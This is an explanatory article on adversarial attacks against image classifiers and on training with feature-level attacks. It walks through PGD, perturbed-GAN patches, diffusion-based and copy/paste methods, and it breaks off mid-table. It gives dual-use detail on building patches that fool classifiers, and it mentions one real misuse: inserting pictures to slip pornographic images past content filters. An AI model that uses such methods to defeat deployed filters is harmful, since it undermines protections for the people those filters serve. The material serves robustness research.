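# Adversarial training on feature-level attacks for more robust vision models

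## What are adversarial attacks and adversarial training?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model answer wrongly, even though a person would still get it right. In adversarial training, the most studied defence, developers make such inputs, keep the correct labels on them, and train the model on them. For image classifiers, they have mostly used attacks that shift pixel values by amounts too small to notice. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, suggested also training on attacks that a person can see and name, such as changing an animal's markings or adding an object to the picture.

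### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a function from pixels to labels. A typical classifier for ImageNet, a dataset of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels as input. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so the model receives 150,528 numbers. It passes them through many layers of arithmetic, whose adjustable constants are the model's parameters, and outputs a probability for each class. The class with the highest probability is the predicted label.

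The loss measures how wrong that answer is. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. If a photo shows a bee, the loss is about 0.1 when the model gives "bee" 90% and 4.6 when it gives "bee" 1%. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters shows how the loss would change if each parameter went up slightly. Training nudges all the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, many thousands of times.

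The same calculation also gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which is how the loss would change if, for example, the blue value in one corner increased slightly. Anyone who has the model's parameters can use this gradient, as most attacks do, to change the image so that the loss increases, without changing the model.

### Pixel-level attacks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that neural networks misclassify certain altered images that look no different from ordinary ones. Attackers usually work under a numerical limit so that the picture keeps its meaning. The most common, an L-infinity limit, caps the change to any single colour value. For example, a limit of 4/255 lets a value of 120 end up anywhere from 116 to 124. All 150,528 colour values in a 224 × 224 image can change at once.

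Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such tiny changes matter because their effects add up. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results. If there are 150,528 inputs, every weight has a size of 0.01, and each input moves by 4/255 in the direction that increases the sum, the sum rises by 4/255 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 24. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the sum by about 0.06. For scale, a gap of 5 between the scores of two classes already means odds of about 150 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same method to work. Their attack moves every input value by the full limit in a single step, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. With a much looser limit of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to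 1, it caused a network that read handwritten digits to misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

They then trained a network on these attacks, making fresh ones as the network changed, and the error rate on attacked images fell to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size did almost nothing. However, the 17.9% was measured against the same one-step attack that they had used in training. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) later found that networks trained on one-step attacks with a large limit can overfit to the narrow set of images these attacks produce, and fail completely against an attack that takes several steps.

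### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem with another inside it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label, L for the loss and δ for the change to the image. S is the set of changes the attacker can make, for example all changes within 4/255. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed change that gives the highest loss. The developer then looks for parameters that make this worst-case loss as low as possible on average over the data, which is the outer minimization.

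Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss when it serves as an attack:

1. Start at a random point within the limit around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the current image.
3. Move every colour value by a fixed step, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
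4. Project: put any value that has left the allowed range back to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times.

In symbols, with α as the step size and Π as the projection, each round computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)$$

Suppose a colour value in the original image is 120, and the limit and step size are both 4. The random start puts the value at 121, the first step takes it to 125, and the projection returns it to 124. If the gradient changes sign in the next round, the value drops to 120. Training on ImageNet commonly uses three rounds per image, while tests often use far more.

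The outer update is ordinary training on the altered images, which keep their original labels. The developer computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters and moves the parameters a little to lower the loss. The search for attacks then starts over on the next batch against the updated model, since the old attacks exploited weaknesses that the model may no longer have.

It is not obvious that this works, because the worst-case image shifts whenever the parameters do, so a step that helps against the current attack might leave the model more vulnerable to a different one. Mądry and colleagues appealed to Danskin's theorem, which says that the gradient at the inner maximum can be used to reduce the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for neural networks (the function has kinks, and PGD finds only approximate maxima), but the worst-case loss still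 fell steadily in their experiments. To check whether PGD was missing stronger attacks, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of five test images on two small datasets. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which is decent evidence, though not proof, that PGD gets close to the worst case within an L-infinity limit. They also found that the model needs enough capacity, since small networks trained against a strong attack predicted the same class for every image.

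If the loss is low even for the worst change in S, then no change in S fools the model. This is a kind of guarantee, but it covers only changes in S. The objective does not require S to be a box around the pixel values, and Mądry and colleagues named broader notions of similarity between images as a direction for future work. Training on feature-level attacks means choosing a different S. The formula stays the same, but the evidence that a search that takes little compute comes near the worst case does not necessarily apply to the new S.

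### Measuring the result

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack, and it means little unless the attack is named. Many published figures use AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four robust ImageNet classifiers, all adversarially trained with a perturbation limit of 4/255. The best has 79.7% clean accuracy and 62.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at that limit, and the weakest has 71.0% and 42.2%.

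In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found that 30 such models averaged 73.1% clean accuracy and 46.7% robust accuracy. Normally trained models with the same architectures did about 8.5 points better on clean images. Many of those baselines came from the original training recipes rather than improved ones, so the true loss of clean accuracy may be somewhat larger. Scale helps a good deal. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a billion-parameter model on more than a billion images and reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record. Even that model misclassifies 29% of the attacked images, although the attacker can change each colour value by at most four steps out of 255.

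Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows and wants. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, or builds the attack on another model and hopes it also works on the target. A targeted attack tries to make the model predict a particular wrong class, while an untargeted attack tries to cause any mistake. A universal attack is a single alteration that works on any image.

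An attack family is the set of all attacks that one method can make, such as every change within 4/255 or every patch that a given image generator can draw. Robustness to one family may not extend to another, so testers need a held-out family that they use only for testing. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built an early benchmark on this principle in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They advised its users not to train on its attacks, which include simulated fog and snow that an optimiser arranges to cause mistakes.

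### Dropping the pixel limit

The pixel limit is mainly a convenience. A picture of a bee still shows a bee after each colour value has moved by four steps, so it can keep its label without anyone checking it. Real attackers don't have to stay within this limit. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a stop sign. An attacker could put stickers on an existing sign or make a new one with a different font or a smaller size. If people still recognise it as a stop sign, a classifier that doesn't has made a mistake.

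Let o(x) be the label that a person gives to image x, and f(x) the classifier's label. An unrestricted adversarial example is any image that people can label and for which f(x) ≠ o(x). The traditional definition also requires x to be within a small distance of a test image that has the same true label and that the classifier labels correctly. Every traditional adversarial example is also an unrestricted one, but not the other way round.

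*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) turned the idea into rules for a contest. Defenders submit a model that tells birds from bicycles. The model may abstain when it is unsure, but on no more than a fifth of a set of ordinary images. Attackers may submit any picture, and they win if every human judge agrees on what it shows and the model confidently gives the other answer. Song and colleagues used a less strict rule, the majority vote of five paid annotators. Unanimity seems safer, since a digit that three people in five read as a 7 may just be badly drawn.

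Without the limit, a person or a reliable substitute has to check what each image shows. The unrestricted definition also makes training harder, because it includes even unmodified photos that the model misclassifies and gives an algorithm no particular region to search. To use the definition in the min-max objective, a developer has to choose a searchable family of changes that usually preserve the true label.

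### Feature-level attacks and the proposal

Feature-level attacks change something that a person can see and describe, such as shape, texture, colour or an added object. In an example from Casper and colleagues, a standard classifier was 55% confident that a photo showed a bee. After they pasted a picture of a traffic light into the photo, the classifier was 97% confident that it showed a fly. This example was selected for its success, since for each pasting of this kind they displayed the six images out of 50 on which it worked best. They also made a pixel-level patch to cause the same bee-to-fly mistake, and it was a fine-grained texture with no coherent object in it. The two kinds of attack differ in whether a person can say what has changed, not in whether the change is visible. Most feature-level attacks come from searching over the latent of an image generator, the internal numbers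 from which it produces a picture.

Other authors call these attacks "semantic", which appears in the titles of at least three papers that Casper and colleagues cite. Some also use "feature-level" for a different technique, which changes the latent values inside the classifier under attack. The changed values need not correspond to any picture. Goodfellow and colleagues tried perturbing hidden layers in 2014, and some of their networks learned to make the hidden values so large that the perturbation no longer mattered.

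Casper and colleagues were mostly interested in using attacks to find out what a classifier has learned, and the training proposal takes up a single paragraph in the 2022 version of their paper. They noted that adversarial training makes a model more robust to the attacks that developers train on, but doesn't guarantee robustness to others. Feature-level attacks are a different kind of attack from pixel-level ones, and the pasted traffic light exposes a failure that the usual training does not address. The researchers therefore expected training on broader classes of attack, including their own, to help in designing more robust models, and cited a small test in their appendix as a promising sign.

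If adversarial training protects mainly against the attacks in the training set, training on one generator's patches might protect mainly against that generator's patches. The proposal would be much more useful if the model learned something general, such as not to treat coloured circles as evidence of a fly, but the argument for it does not by itself show that this would happen.

Casper and colleagues said the difficulty of producing feature-level attacks could be a bottleneck for large-scale adversarial training. An attack that has to work on any image, survive changes such as blurring and rotation, and not look like its target class succeeds less often, takes longer to make and needs more screening. For a test with printed patches, they generated 100 and kept the 10 that fooled the classifier most strongly. They also expected the image generator's quality and speed to ultimately limit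 these attacks, and recommended using better generators in later work.

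## How are feature-level attacks made?

Nearly every feature-level attack uses a process that makes or edits pictures, such as an image generator, a 3D renderer or a colour filter. The attacker keeps the classifier fixed and adjusts the numbers that control this process until the resulting picture fools the classifier. The choice of process largely determines what can change in the picture. It also determines S, the set of changes in the min-max objective, for a developer who wants to train on the attacks.

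### Perturbing the layers of a generator

Before diffusion models, most generator-based attacks used generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, two networks train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator tries to distinguish those images from real photos. BigGAN, which was trained on ImageNet, also takes a class label as input, so it can generate images of a chosen class, such as volcanoes or bees.

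A generator builds its picture from coarse to fine. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020) used a face generator whose first layer outputs a 4 × 4 grid with 512 numbers at each position. Later layers repeatedly double the grid's height and width, up to 512 × 512, and the last one turns the numbers at each position into a colour. Each position in the first grid corresponds to a block of 128 × 128 pixels in the finished image. If an attacker changes the numbers there, all the later layers build on the change, and it usually comes out as something coherent, like a different outline. Each position in the 256 × 256 grid corresponds to only four pixels. Dunn and colleagues give the example of a building, where a change in an early layer might alter the building's shape and a change in a late layer might alter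 the texture of a brick.

Their main experiments attacked BigGAN. Let g₁ to gₙ be the generator's layers, and let aᵢ₋₁ be the generator's latent after layer i − 1. The attack adds a perturbation pᵢ to what each layer outputs:

$$g_i'(a_{i-1}) = g_i(a_{i-1}) + p_i$$

The perturbed generator is the chain of these layers, starting from the random input z, which gets a perturbation of its own:

$$g'(z;\,p_0,\dots,p_n) = (g_n' \circ g_{n-1}' \circ \dots \circ g_1')(z + p_0)$$

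If all the perturbations are zero, the generator produces its original image. The attacker can hold some of them at zero to limit the attack to coarse or fine features. Dunn and colleagues perturbed BigGAN at 18 places, and then at only the first, middle or last six.

The numbers inside a generator differ widely in scale. If one usually lies between −1 and 1 and another between −0.1 and 0.1, adding 0.5 is a moderate change to the first but takes the second far outside the range the later layers were trained on. The researchers therefore measured the standard deviation σᵢ of every number in each layer and added pᵢ ⊙ σᵢ instead of pᵢ, where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, so that a perturbation of 1 always shifts a number by one standard deviation.

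For each image they picked a wrong label t at random and minimised the gap between the classifier's highest score and its score for t:

$$\ell(f(x), t) = \max_{j} f(x)_j - f(x)_t$$

The gap closes when t becomes the top class. Because the classifier and the generator are both differentiable, the attacker can compute how each perturbation affects the gap and follow the gradient, as in a pixel-level attack.

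Without a size limit, the optimiser could redraw the volcano as a goldfish, and "goldfish" would then be the right answer. Dunn and colleagues therefore limited the combined size of all the perturbations (the square root of the sum of their squares). The limit started at 1, and after every step they multiplied it by 1.03 and added 0.1, so it reached about 16 after 50 steps and 80 after 100. A typical attack took on the order of 100 steps. The search ended once the classifier gave the target label, so it found a fairly small perturbation, though not necessarily the smallest. In one result that the classifier labelled "goldfish", the sky over a volcano had darkened, lava was erupting, a rocky outcrop had appeared in the foreground, and the texture of the trees and clouds had changed slightly.

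PGD, by contrast, fixes the limit and looks for the highest loss within it. Raising the limit until the attack succeeds measures how robust a classifier is, but it doesn't define one set S to train on. A developer could fix the limit instead, but some attacks would then fail. Some images within the limit would also still show a different class, which is why Dunn and colleagues had five people vote on what each image showed.

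The generator limits the attack in two ways. The attack starts from a generated image, so it can't be applied directly to a photo in the training set. GANs also tend to miss some of the variety in the photos they are trained on, so the search can't find changes that the generator never learned to produce.

### Patches, regions and channels

Casper and colleagues also perturbed BigGAN's latent, but they confined each change to a fixed part of the image or of the latent. Most of their attacks are both universal and targeted, meaning that a single perturbation is meant to make the classifier label any image as a chosen class, such as "fly".

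In a patch attack, the generator produces a small square picture, which the attacker pastes over 1/16 of an ordinary photo. In a 224 × 224 image, the patch is 56 × 56 pixels. Casper and colleagues found that patch attacks were generally the most successful of their attacks.

A region attack changes an image while a generator is producing it. At one of the generator's layers, the latent is a stack of grids called channels, and the attack replaces a square column that runs through all of them and takes up 1/8 of the latent. The remaining layers then blend the new content into the scene. To make a generalized patch, the attacker compares the image before and after a region attack, blurs the differences, and cuts out the 10% of pixels that changed most. The patch can have any shape, and the attacker can paste it into other images.

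Channel attacks cover the full height and width of the image but alter only a quarter of its channels, like changing only the red in a photo. They mostly change texture. Channel attacks on single images were very easy to make, but universal ones were difficult, so the researchers instead made perturbations that work on any generated image of one source class.

All four attacks minimise the same kind of loss:

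$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\,\mathrm{CE}(C(a),\,y_{\text{targ}}) + R(a)\,\big], \qquad a = A(x,\delta,t,l)$$

Here δ is the perturbation to the generator's latent, x is a source image, t is a random transformation and l is a random location for the patch. The function A combines these into the attacked image a, and C is the classifier. CE is the cross-entropy for the target class, which is low when the classifier is confident in the wrong answer the attacker wants. R, explained below, penalises features that are hard for a person to interpret.

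The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over source images, transformations and locations. Averaging makes the attack universal, because a δ that relies on a quirk of one photo or position won't work well across the rest. For patches, the transformations are colour shifts, blur, noise, rotation and changes of perspective, which imitate how a printed patch might look on camera.

The penalty has four terms:

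$$R(a) = \lambda_1\,TV(a) + \lambda_2\,D(q) + \lambda_3\,H(C'(q)) - \lambda_4\,\mathrm{CE}(C'(q),\,y_{\text{targ}})$$

- TV(a), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels in the attacked image a. It discourages fine, noisy patterns.
- q is the patch, cut out of a and enlarged to a full image. D(q) is the logistic loss of a GAN discriminator, which is high when the discriminator judges q to be fake, so this term pushes the patch to look realistic.
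- H is the entropy of the output of a classifier C′, which may or may not be the one under attack. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many classes. Lowering it makes the patch look like one particular thing.
- The last term has a minus sign, so the attack benefits when C′ does not see the target class in the patch.

The weights λ₁ to λ₄ set how much each term counts. The last three terms are optional and are meant to produce what Casper and colleagues call a disguise, where the patch looks like a definite object other than the target class. The object isn't specified in advance. The researchers used classifiers with pixel-level adversarial training for C′ because these gave patches that were easier to interpret. They also penalised LPIPS, which uses a neural network's features to measure how different two images look, for region attacks and generalized patches.

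A patch counted as disguised if the attacked classifier, shown the patch alone, didn't give it the target label. This is a weaker test than asking a person. One patch with pufferfish as its target clearly shows a crane, and the classifier labels it as one, but the bird's colours and patterning are rather like a pufferfish's. When the patch is small, the crane may become hard to make out while the pufferfish pattern remains. Casper and colleagues accept that a patch is arguably not adversarial to the extent that it resembles its target. Such patches also pose a practical problem for training, because an image containing one might reasonably have two labels and the training set would give it only one.

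Still, a patch's resemblance to the target class doesn't explain much of its effect. When the researchers shrank ordinary photos of the target class and pasted them in as patches, the classifier's mean confidence in that class was 0.0024. They also compared seven versions of the method, using 250 disguised patches from each. The version without the generator or the disguise terms, which amounts to an older pixel-level patch attack, fooled the classifier least.

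To test the ten printed patches, the researchers photographed each one beside nine household objects, including a banana, a backpack and a toaster. The classifier recognised all nine objects when no patch was there. With a patch in view, its confidence in the patch's target class averaged 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.318. This large spread means that some photos fooled the classifier badly and others hardly at all. The 90 photos share ten patches and nine objects, so they are not 90 independent tests. The researchers had also chosen these ten patches for their strength, so a typical patch would presumably do worse. Still, the attack worked in some photos even after the patches were printed and photographed, which suggests that it doesn't depend on exact pixel values.

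These attacks need the gradients of a classifier, but not necessarily the one being attacked. Casper and colleagues optimised 64 attacks of each kind against a group of seven classifiers, then tested them on a ResNet-50, a standard classifier outside the group. Many failed, but a sizable fraction raised the ResNet-50's mean confidence in the target class above 0.1.

### Copy/paste attacks

A generated patch may appear to work because of something a person can name, such as coloured circles, when the classifier is really responding to a subtle pattern that nobody notices. The copy/paste test checks this by replacing the generated patch with a photo of a real object. Casper and colleagues proceeded as follows:

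1. Choose a source class and a target class, such as bee and fly.
2. Make several attacks that turn pictures of the source class into the target, without the disguise terms.
3. Look through the results for a recurring motif that resembles a real object. The bee-to-fly attacks contained coloured balls, which suggested a traffic light.
4. Paste photos of that object into photos of the source class and run the classifier.

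The traffic light that made the model label a bee a "fly" was found this way. The photo of the traffic light wasn't made by an optimiser, so a hidden pattern from the generated patches can't have caused the mistake. Some other property of the photo, such as its colours or contrast, might have. The researchers considered only ten candidate photos of objects for most class pairs, which makes success by chance less likely. But they reported confidences only for the most successful images, so the test shows that the mistake happens and gives little evidence of how common it is.

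The mistake also seems to depend on the combination. When the researchers optimised images from scratch to maximise the classifier's output for "fly", they found little in them that resembled a traffic light. They also found that a blue object could make the classifier label an Indian elephant as an African one, even though images optimised for "African elephant" were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant". If classifiers have many weaknesses of this kind, a developer can't find them all by studying one class at a time.

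People have also used copy/paste attacks outside the laboratory, inserting small pictures into pornographic images to get them past content filters. These attacks are useful as training data because every part of the image comes from a real photo, but a person has to spot the motif. Casper and colleagues point to follow-up work that automates this search.

### Attribute editing, rendering and hand-coded changes

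Some generators edit a photo according to a list of attributes. Given a portrait and the attribute "blonde hair", they return the same face with blonde hair. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, turned one of these into an attack on face verification, the task of deciding whether two photos show the same person. Let c be the photo's attributes and c-new the edited ones. The first half of the generator, G-enc, computes a latent for each, and the attack mixes the two:

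$$f^{*} = \beta \odot G_{\text{enc}}(x, c) + (1-\beta) \odot G_{\text{enc}}(x, c^{\text{new}})$$

The second half of the generator turns the mixture f* into a picture. The attacker chooses each entry of β between 0 and 1, where all ones give the original portrait and all zeros give the fully edited one. The attacker searches for values in between that make the verification system mistake the face for someone else's, and a smoothness penalty keeps neighbouring positions from getting very different values. Qiu and colleagues found that the search needs separate mixing weights, rather than one for the whole edit, to succeed while keeping good picture quality.

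This gives an unusually clear limit on the change, since each number in the generator's latent must stay between its original and edited values. The attacks fooled a commercial face verification service 67.7% of the time without any trial queries to it. The method needs a generator trained on images with attribute labels, which are easy to find for faces but much scarcer for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The researchers did extend it to street scenes, where adding an object beside a pedestrian made a network overlook the pedestrian.

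Rendering attacks replace the neural generator with 3D graphics. A scene is a list of numbers θ that gives the objects' position, rotation and colour, the lighting and the camera angle, and a renderer R turns it into an image. If the renderer is differentiable, the attacker can compute how each of these numbers affects the classifier F. Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, looked for the smallest change π that alters the prediction:

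$$\min_{\pi}\; \nu(\pi) \quad \text{such that} \quad F(R(\theta+\pi)) \neq F(R(\theta))$$

The function ν measures the size of the change. A bus is still a bus when it turns or the light dims, so its label probably remains correct. It is less clear how to choose ν because, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge, there is no obvious way to compare the size of a rotation with the size of a colour change.

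On rendered objects from 12 classes, their strongest attack cut the accuracy of VGG-16, an older classifier, from 98.6% to 48.5%. Random rotations of up to 0.75 radians (43 degrees) cut it to 58.2%. Sampling rotations more evenly over the same range lowered accuracy more than any of the gradient attacks did, so an attacker who is allowed to rotate objects that far has little need for gradients. The bigger obstacle is that these attacks need 3D models, which don't exist for most of the photos used to train classifiers.

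The simplest attacks apply a hand-coded formula that shifts the hue, rotates or blurs the picture, or lays artificial fog over it. The attacker searches over a few settings, or over the arrangement of the fog. These attacks need no generator, and within a sensible range they rarely change what a picture shows. Dunn and colleagues call them context-insensitive because the formula treats a dog and the lawn behind it alike, so it can't lengthen the dog's ears or move the dog to a beach.

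### Diffusion-based attacks

Newer attacks mostly use diffusion models instead of GANs. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by a class label or text description, until an image remains. Many diffusion models work on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then turns into pixels.

Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, explain why attacks on GANs often produce poor pictures. A GAN's generator learns only from random inputs, and an input that the attacker has shifted along a gradient is no longer a typical random one. GAN inputs also have few dimensions, so a single push that is strong enough to fool the classifier can distort the picture or turn it into the target class. A diffusion model leaves room for many small pushes instead. After each denoising step, AdvDiff adds a nudge towards the wrong class:

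$$u' = u + s\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_u \log p(w \mid u)$$

Here u is the partly denoised image, u′ is the same image after the nudge, p(w | u) is the probability the classifier gives to the wrong class w, s sets the strength of the attack, and σₜ is the amount of noise in that step. At the same time, the diffusion model steers the image towards the true class, and only this steering preserves the content. Once the image is finished, the method adjusts the starting noise in the same direction and repeats the process, up to five times on ImageNet.

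Dai and colleagues compared AdvDiff with the 2018 GAN attack by Song, Kushman and colleagues, which they rebuilt on BigGAN. AdvDiff fooled a ResNet-50 99.8% of the time, and the GAN attack 96.8%. Turning the images into attacks lowered precision, roughly the share of generated images that could pass for real ones, from 0.95 to 0.81 for the GAN but only from 0.94 to 0.90 for the diffusion model. The Fréchet inception distance, another standard measure of image quality, worsened by 31% for both, though the diffusion model started from a better level. AdvDiff's higher precision is what helps with training, because fewer images have to be thrown away.

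A classifier trained only on clean photos performs poorly on half-denoised images, so adjusting the image with its gradients achieves little in the early steps. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) address this in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*. At each stage, their method takes up to four large denoising steps to get a rough version of the finished image, runs the classifier on it, and uses the gradient to adjust the current, still noisy state. With a vision transformer as the guiding classifier, this look-ahead raised the average attack success rate across several classifiers from 43.3% to 60.1%.

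The method starts from a text prompt such as "Realistic image of boat, specifically, canoe" and denoises two copies of the image, attacking only one. To hold the content fixed, it keeps the attacked copy within a set distance of the other at every step. An attack counts only if the classifier recognises the unattacked copy. In a harder test, the classifier also has to miss the broader category, so mistaking a canoe for another kind of boat doesn't count as a success. With a ResNet-50 as the guide, the method succeeded 47.9% of the time on this test, against 34.9% for the best earlier diffusion attack and 1.8% for AdvDiff. Attacks reach near-perfect rates against the classifier that guides them, but these rates evidently don't carry over to other classifiers and stricter definitions of success.

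Hu and colleagues also combined diffusion with rendering. They had a diffusion model produce 3D objects and attacked them from random camera angles. The classifier's accuracy on videos of the objects fell from 21.5% to 2.8%. Since it recognised so few of the unattacked objects, 3D generation was probably not yet good enough to produce training data.

To attack an existing photo, an attacker can run the denoising backwards and find the noisy latent from which the diffusion model would reproduce that photo. The trouble is that even slight changes to this latent can give a quite different picture. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, therefore first train a small set of extra weights (a LoRA) on the one photo, until the model tends to return to it even from a disturbed latent. Only then do they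 attack:

$$z_T \leftarrow \Pi_{z_T^0+\epsilon_a}\big(z_T + \mu\,\mathrm{sign}(m)\big)$$

This is nearly the PGD update, with the diffusion model's starting latent z_T in place of the pixels. The vector m accumulates gradients from recent rounds, μ is the step size, and the projection Π keeps the latent within εₐ of its original value. The attack ran for ten rounds with μ = 0.04 and εₐ = 0.4, and also added nudges like AdvDiff's during the last denoising steps.

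The attack, guided by a ResNet-50, fooled nine other classifiers 88.0% of the time on average, compared with 59.5% for the best earlier diffusion attack and 41.9% for the best recolouring attack. Passing the photos through the tuned model without an attack raised the error rate only from 6.8% to 7.6%, so rebuilding the image doesn't explain the attack's success. Jiang and colleagues also tried optimising the numbers that encode the text prompt instead of the latent. That version succeeded 62.1% of the time but changed the picture much less, with an LPIPS distance of 0.09 compared with 0.23. So some of the higher success rate comes from larger changes. The success rates include every misclassified image, even any whose true class has changed.

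Using a generator doesn't guarantee a feature-level attack. *Adv-TGD* (2026), a text-guided attack on face recognition, fine-tunes some of the diffusion model's weights. The paper reports that when the attack was moved to FLUX.1, a large transformer-based generator, it tended to succeed by adding fine static to the picture instead of changing the face's structure. Penalties on total variation and LPIPS reduced the static but didn't remove it. Training on these images might mostly teach a model to resist noise, which ordinary adversarial training already does.

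The newest approach avoids the problem by not using gradients at all. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, search over written instructions. A multimodal language model looks at the photo and proposes three edits: one to the background, one to the weather or atmosphere, and one to the material or colour of surfaces. FLUX.2, an image editor that follows text instructions, carries them out. The classifier then scores each result by its margin:

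$$J(p) = \max_{c\neq y} F_c(x_p) - F_y(x_p)$$

Here x_p is the photo after edit p, y is the correct class and F_c is the classifier's confidence in class c. A positive margin means the classifier is wrong. The language model is given the best-scoring edit and the ones that did worse, and proposes new edits in the more promising direction. The method also combines edits, such as a snowy background and a rusty surface, and keeps a combination only if it raises the margin. When the classifier makes a mistake, the language model compares the original and edited photos to check that the main object is still there and that only the requested things have changed. If either check fails, the search continues, up to 100 queries per photo.

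This attack had a higher success rate than four earlier query-based attacks on all eight classifiers tested. The best of the earlier attacks had reached 82.6% on a ResNet-50. The instructions often worked on other photos of the same class too, which could make training data easier to produce if it holds up. One weakness is that the same small language model writes the edits and judges the results, so it could have the same blind spots in both roles. Another is that the attack can only find mistakes that a short instruction can trigger.

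### The families compared

All the attacks in this table need the gradients of the target classifier or a substitute, except where the third column gives an alternative.

| Family | What it changes | What it needs | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed GAN layers (Dunn and colleagues) | Shape, position, colour or texture, depending on the layer | A GAN; works on generated images | Combined size of the perturbations, relaxed until the attack succeeds |
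| Patch and generalized patch (Casper and colleagues) | Adds an object-like feature to an image | A GAN | 1/16 of the image for a patch; 1/8 of the generator's latent for a generalized patch |
| Region and channel (Casper and colleagues) | One part of the scene, or textures throughout | A GAN; works on generated images | 1/8 of the generator's latent for a region, 1/4 for channels |
| Copy/paste (Casper and colleagues) | Adds a real object | Earlier attacks to study, and a person to spot the motif | Only natural photos; size of the pasted object |
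| Attribute editing (Qiu and colleagues) | A named attribute, such as hair colour | A generator trained with attribute labels | Values between the original and the edited image |
| Rendering (Jain and colleagues) | Pose, lighting, colour, camera angle | 3D models and a differentiable renderer | Size of the change to the scene's settings |
| Hand-coded changes | Hue, rotation, blur, fog | A formula; gradients or simple trial and error | Range allowed for each setting |
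| Diffusion from a label or text (Dai and colleagues; Hu and colleagues) | Details of a newly generated image | A diffusion model | Strength of the nudges, or distance from an unattacked copy |
| Diffusion from a photo (Jiang and colleagues) | Mostly subtle details and background | A diffusion model, tuned to each photo | Distance from the photo's original latent in the diffusion model |
| Written edits (Song, Go and Jung) | Background, weather, material and colour | A language model, an image editor and the classifier's confidence scores; no gradients | Three types of edit, and the language model's check |

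## Does training on pixel-level attacks already protect against feature-level ones?

The case for feature-level training, as Casper and colleagues made it, rests on three premises:

- Adversarial training protects a model mainly against the kinds of attack it trains on.
- Feature-level attacks lie outside the pixel limits that developers usually train within.
- Deployed systems run into feature-level failures, because someone attacks them or because ordinary photos happen to set the failures off.

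If all three hold, the usual training leaves a gap that matters in practice, though this wouldn't show that training on feature-level attacks would close it. If pixel-level training already protected well against feature-level attacks, there would be little reason to use a slower method.

A feature-level patch can exceed the limits used in pixel-level training. A patch of 56 × 56 pixels contains 9,408 colour values. An L-infinity limit of 4/255 lets each value change by at most 4, but pasting in a picture of a traffic light can easily change many of them by 100. The other common limit, L2, caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change a few values a lot or many values a little. If the patch changes each value by about 80, its L2 size is 80 × √9,408, or about 7,800. The largest L2 limit in the training experiments below is 4,800, and training at that limit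 reduced clean accuracy by 18 points.

Some generator-based attacks are exceptions, like the one in *Adv-TGD* that added fine static. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, in which an image made with nudges like AdvDiff's is nearly identical to the one made without them.

Pixel-level training might also help against attacks outside the limit, because a model that learns to ignore faint textures might become more robust to larger changes too. This would need to be tested.

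### Coarse and fine changes

Dunn and colleagues ran such a test with their attack on BigGAN's layers. Two of their four ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 with 76.2% clean accuracy and an EfficientNet-B4 with 85.2%, had normal training. The EfficientNet-B4 was the most accurate classifier they could get trained weights for. The other two were pixel-trained ResNet-50s, meaning they had adversarial training on pixel-level attacks. One trained within an L2 limit and had 57.9% clean accuracy. The other trained on one-step attacks within an L-infinity limit of 4/255 and had 55.5%.

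The table gives the average size of the perturbation at which each classifier switched to the attacker's target label. A larger number means a more robust classifier. Only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Classifier | Training | All layers | First six (coarse changes) | Middle six | Last six (fine changes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Normal | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
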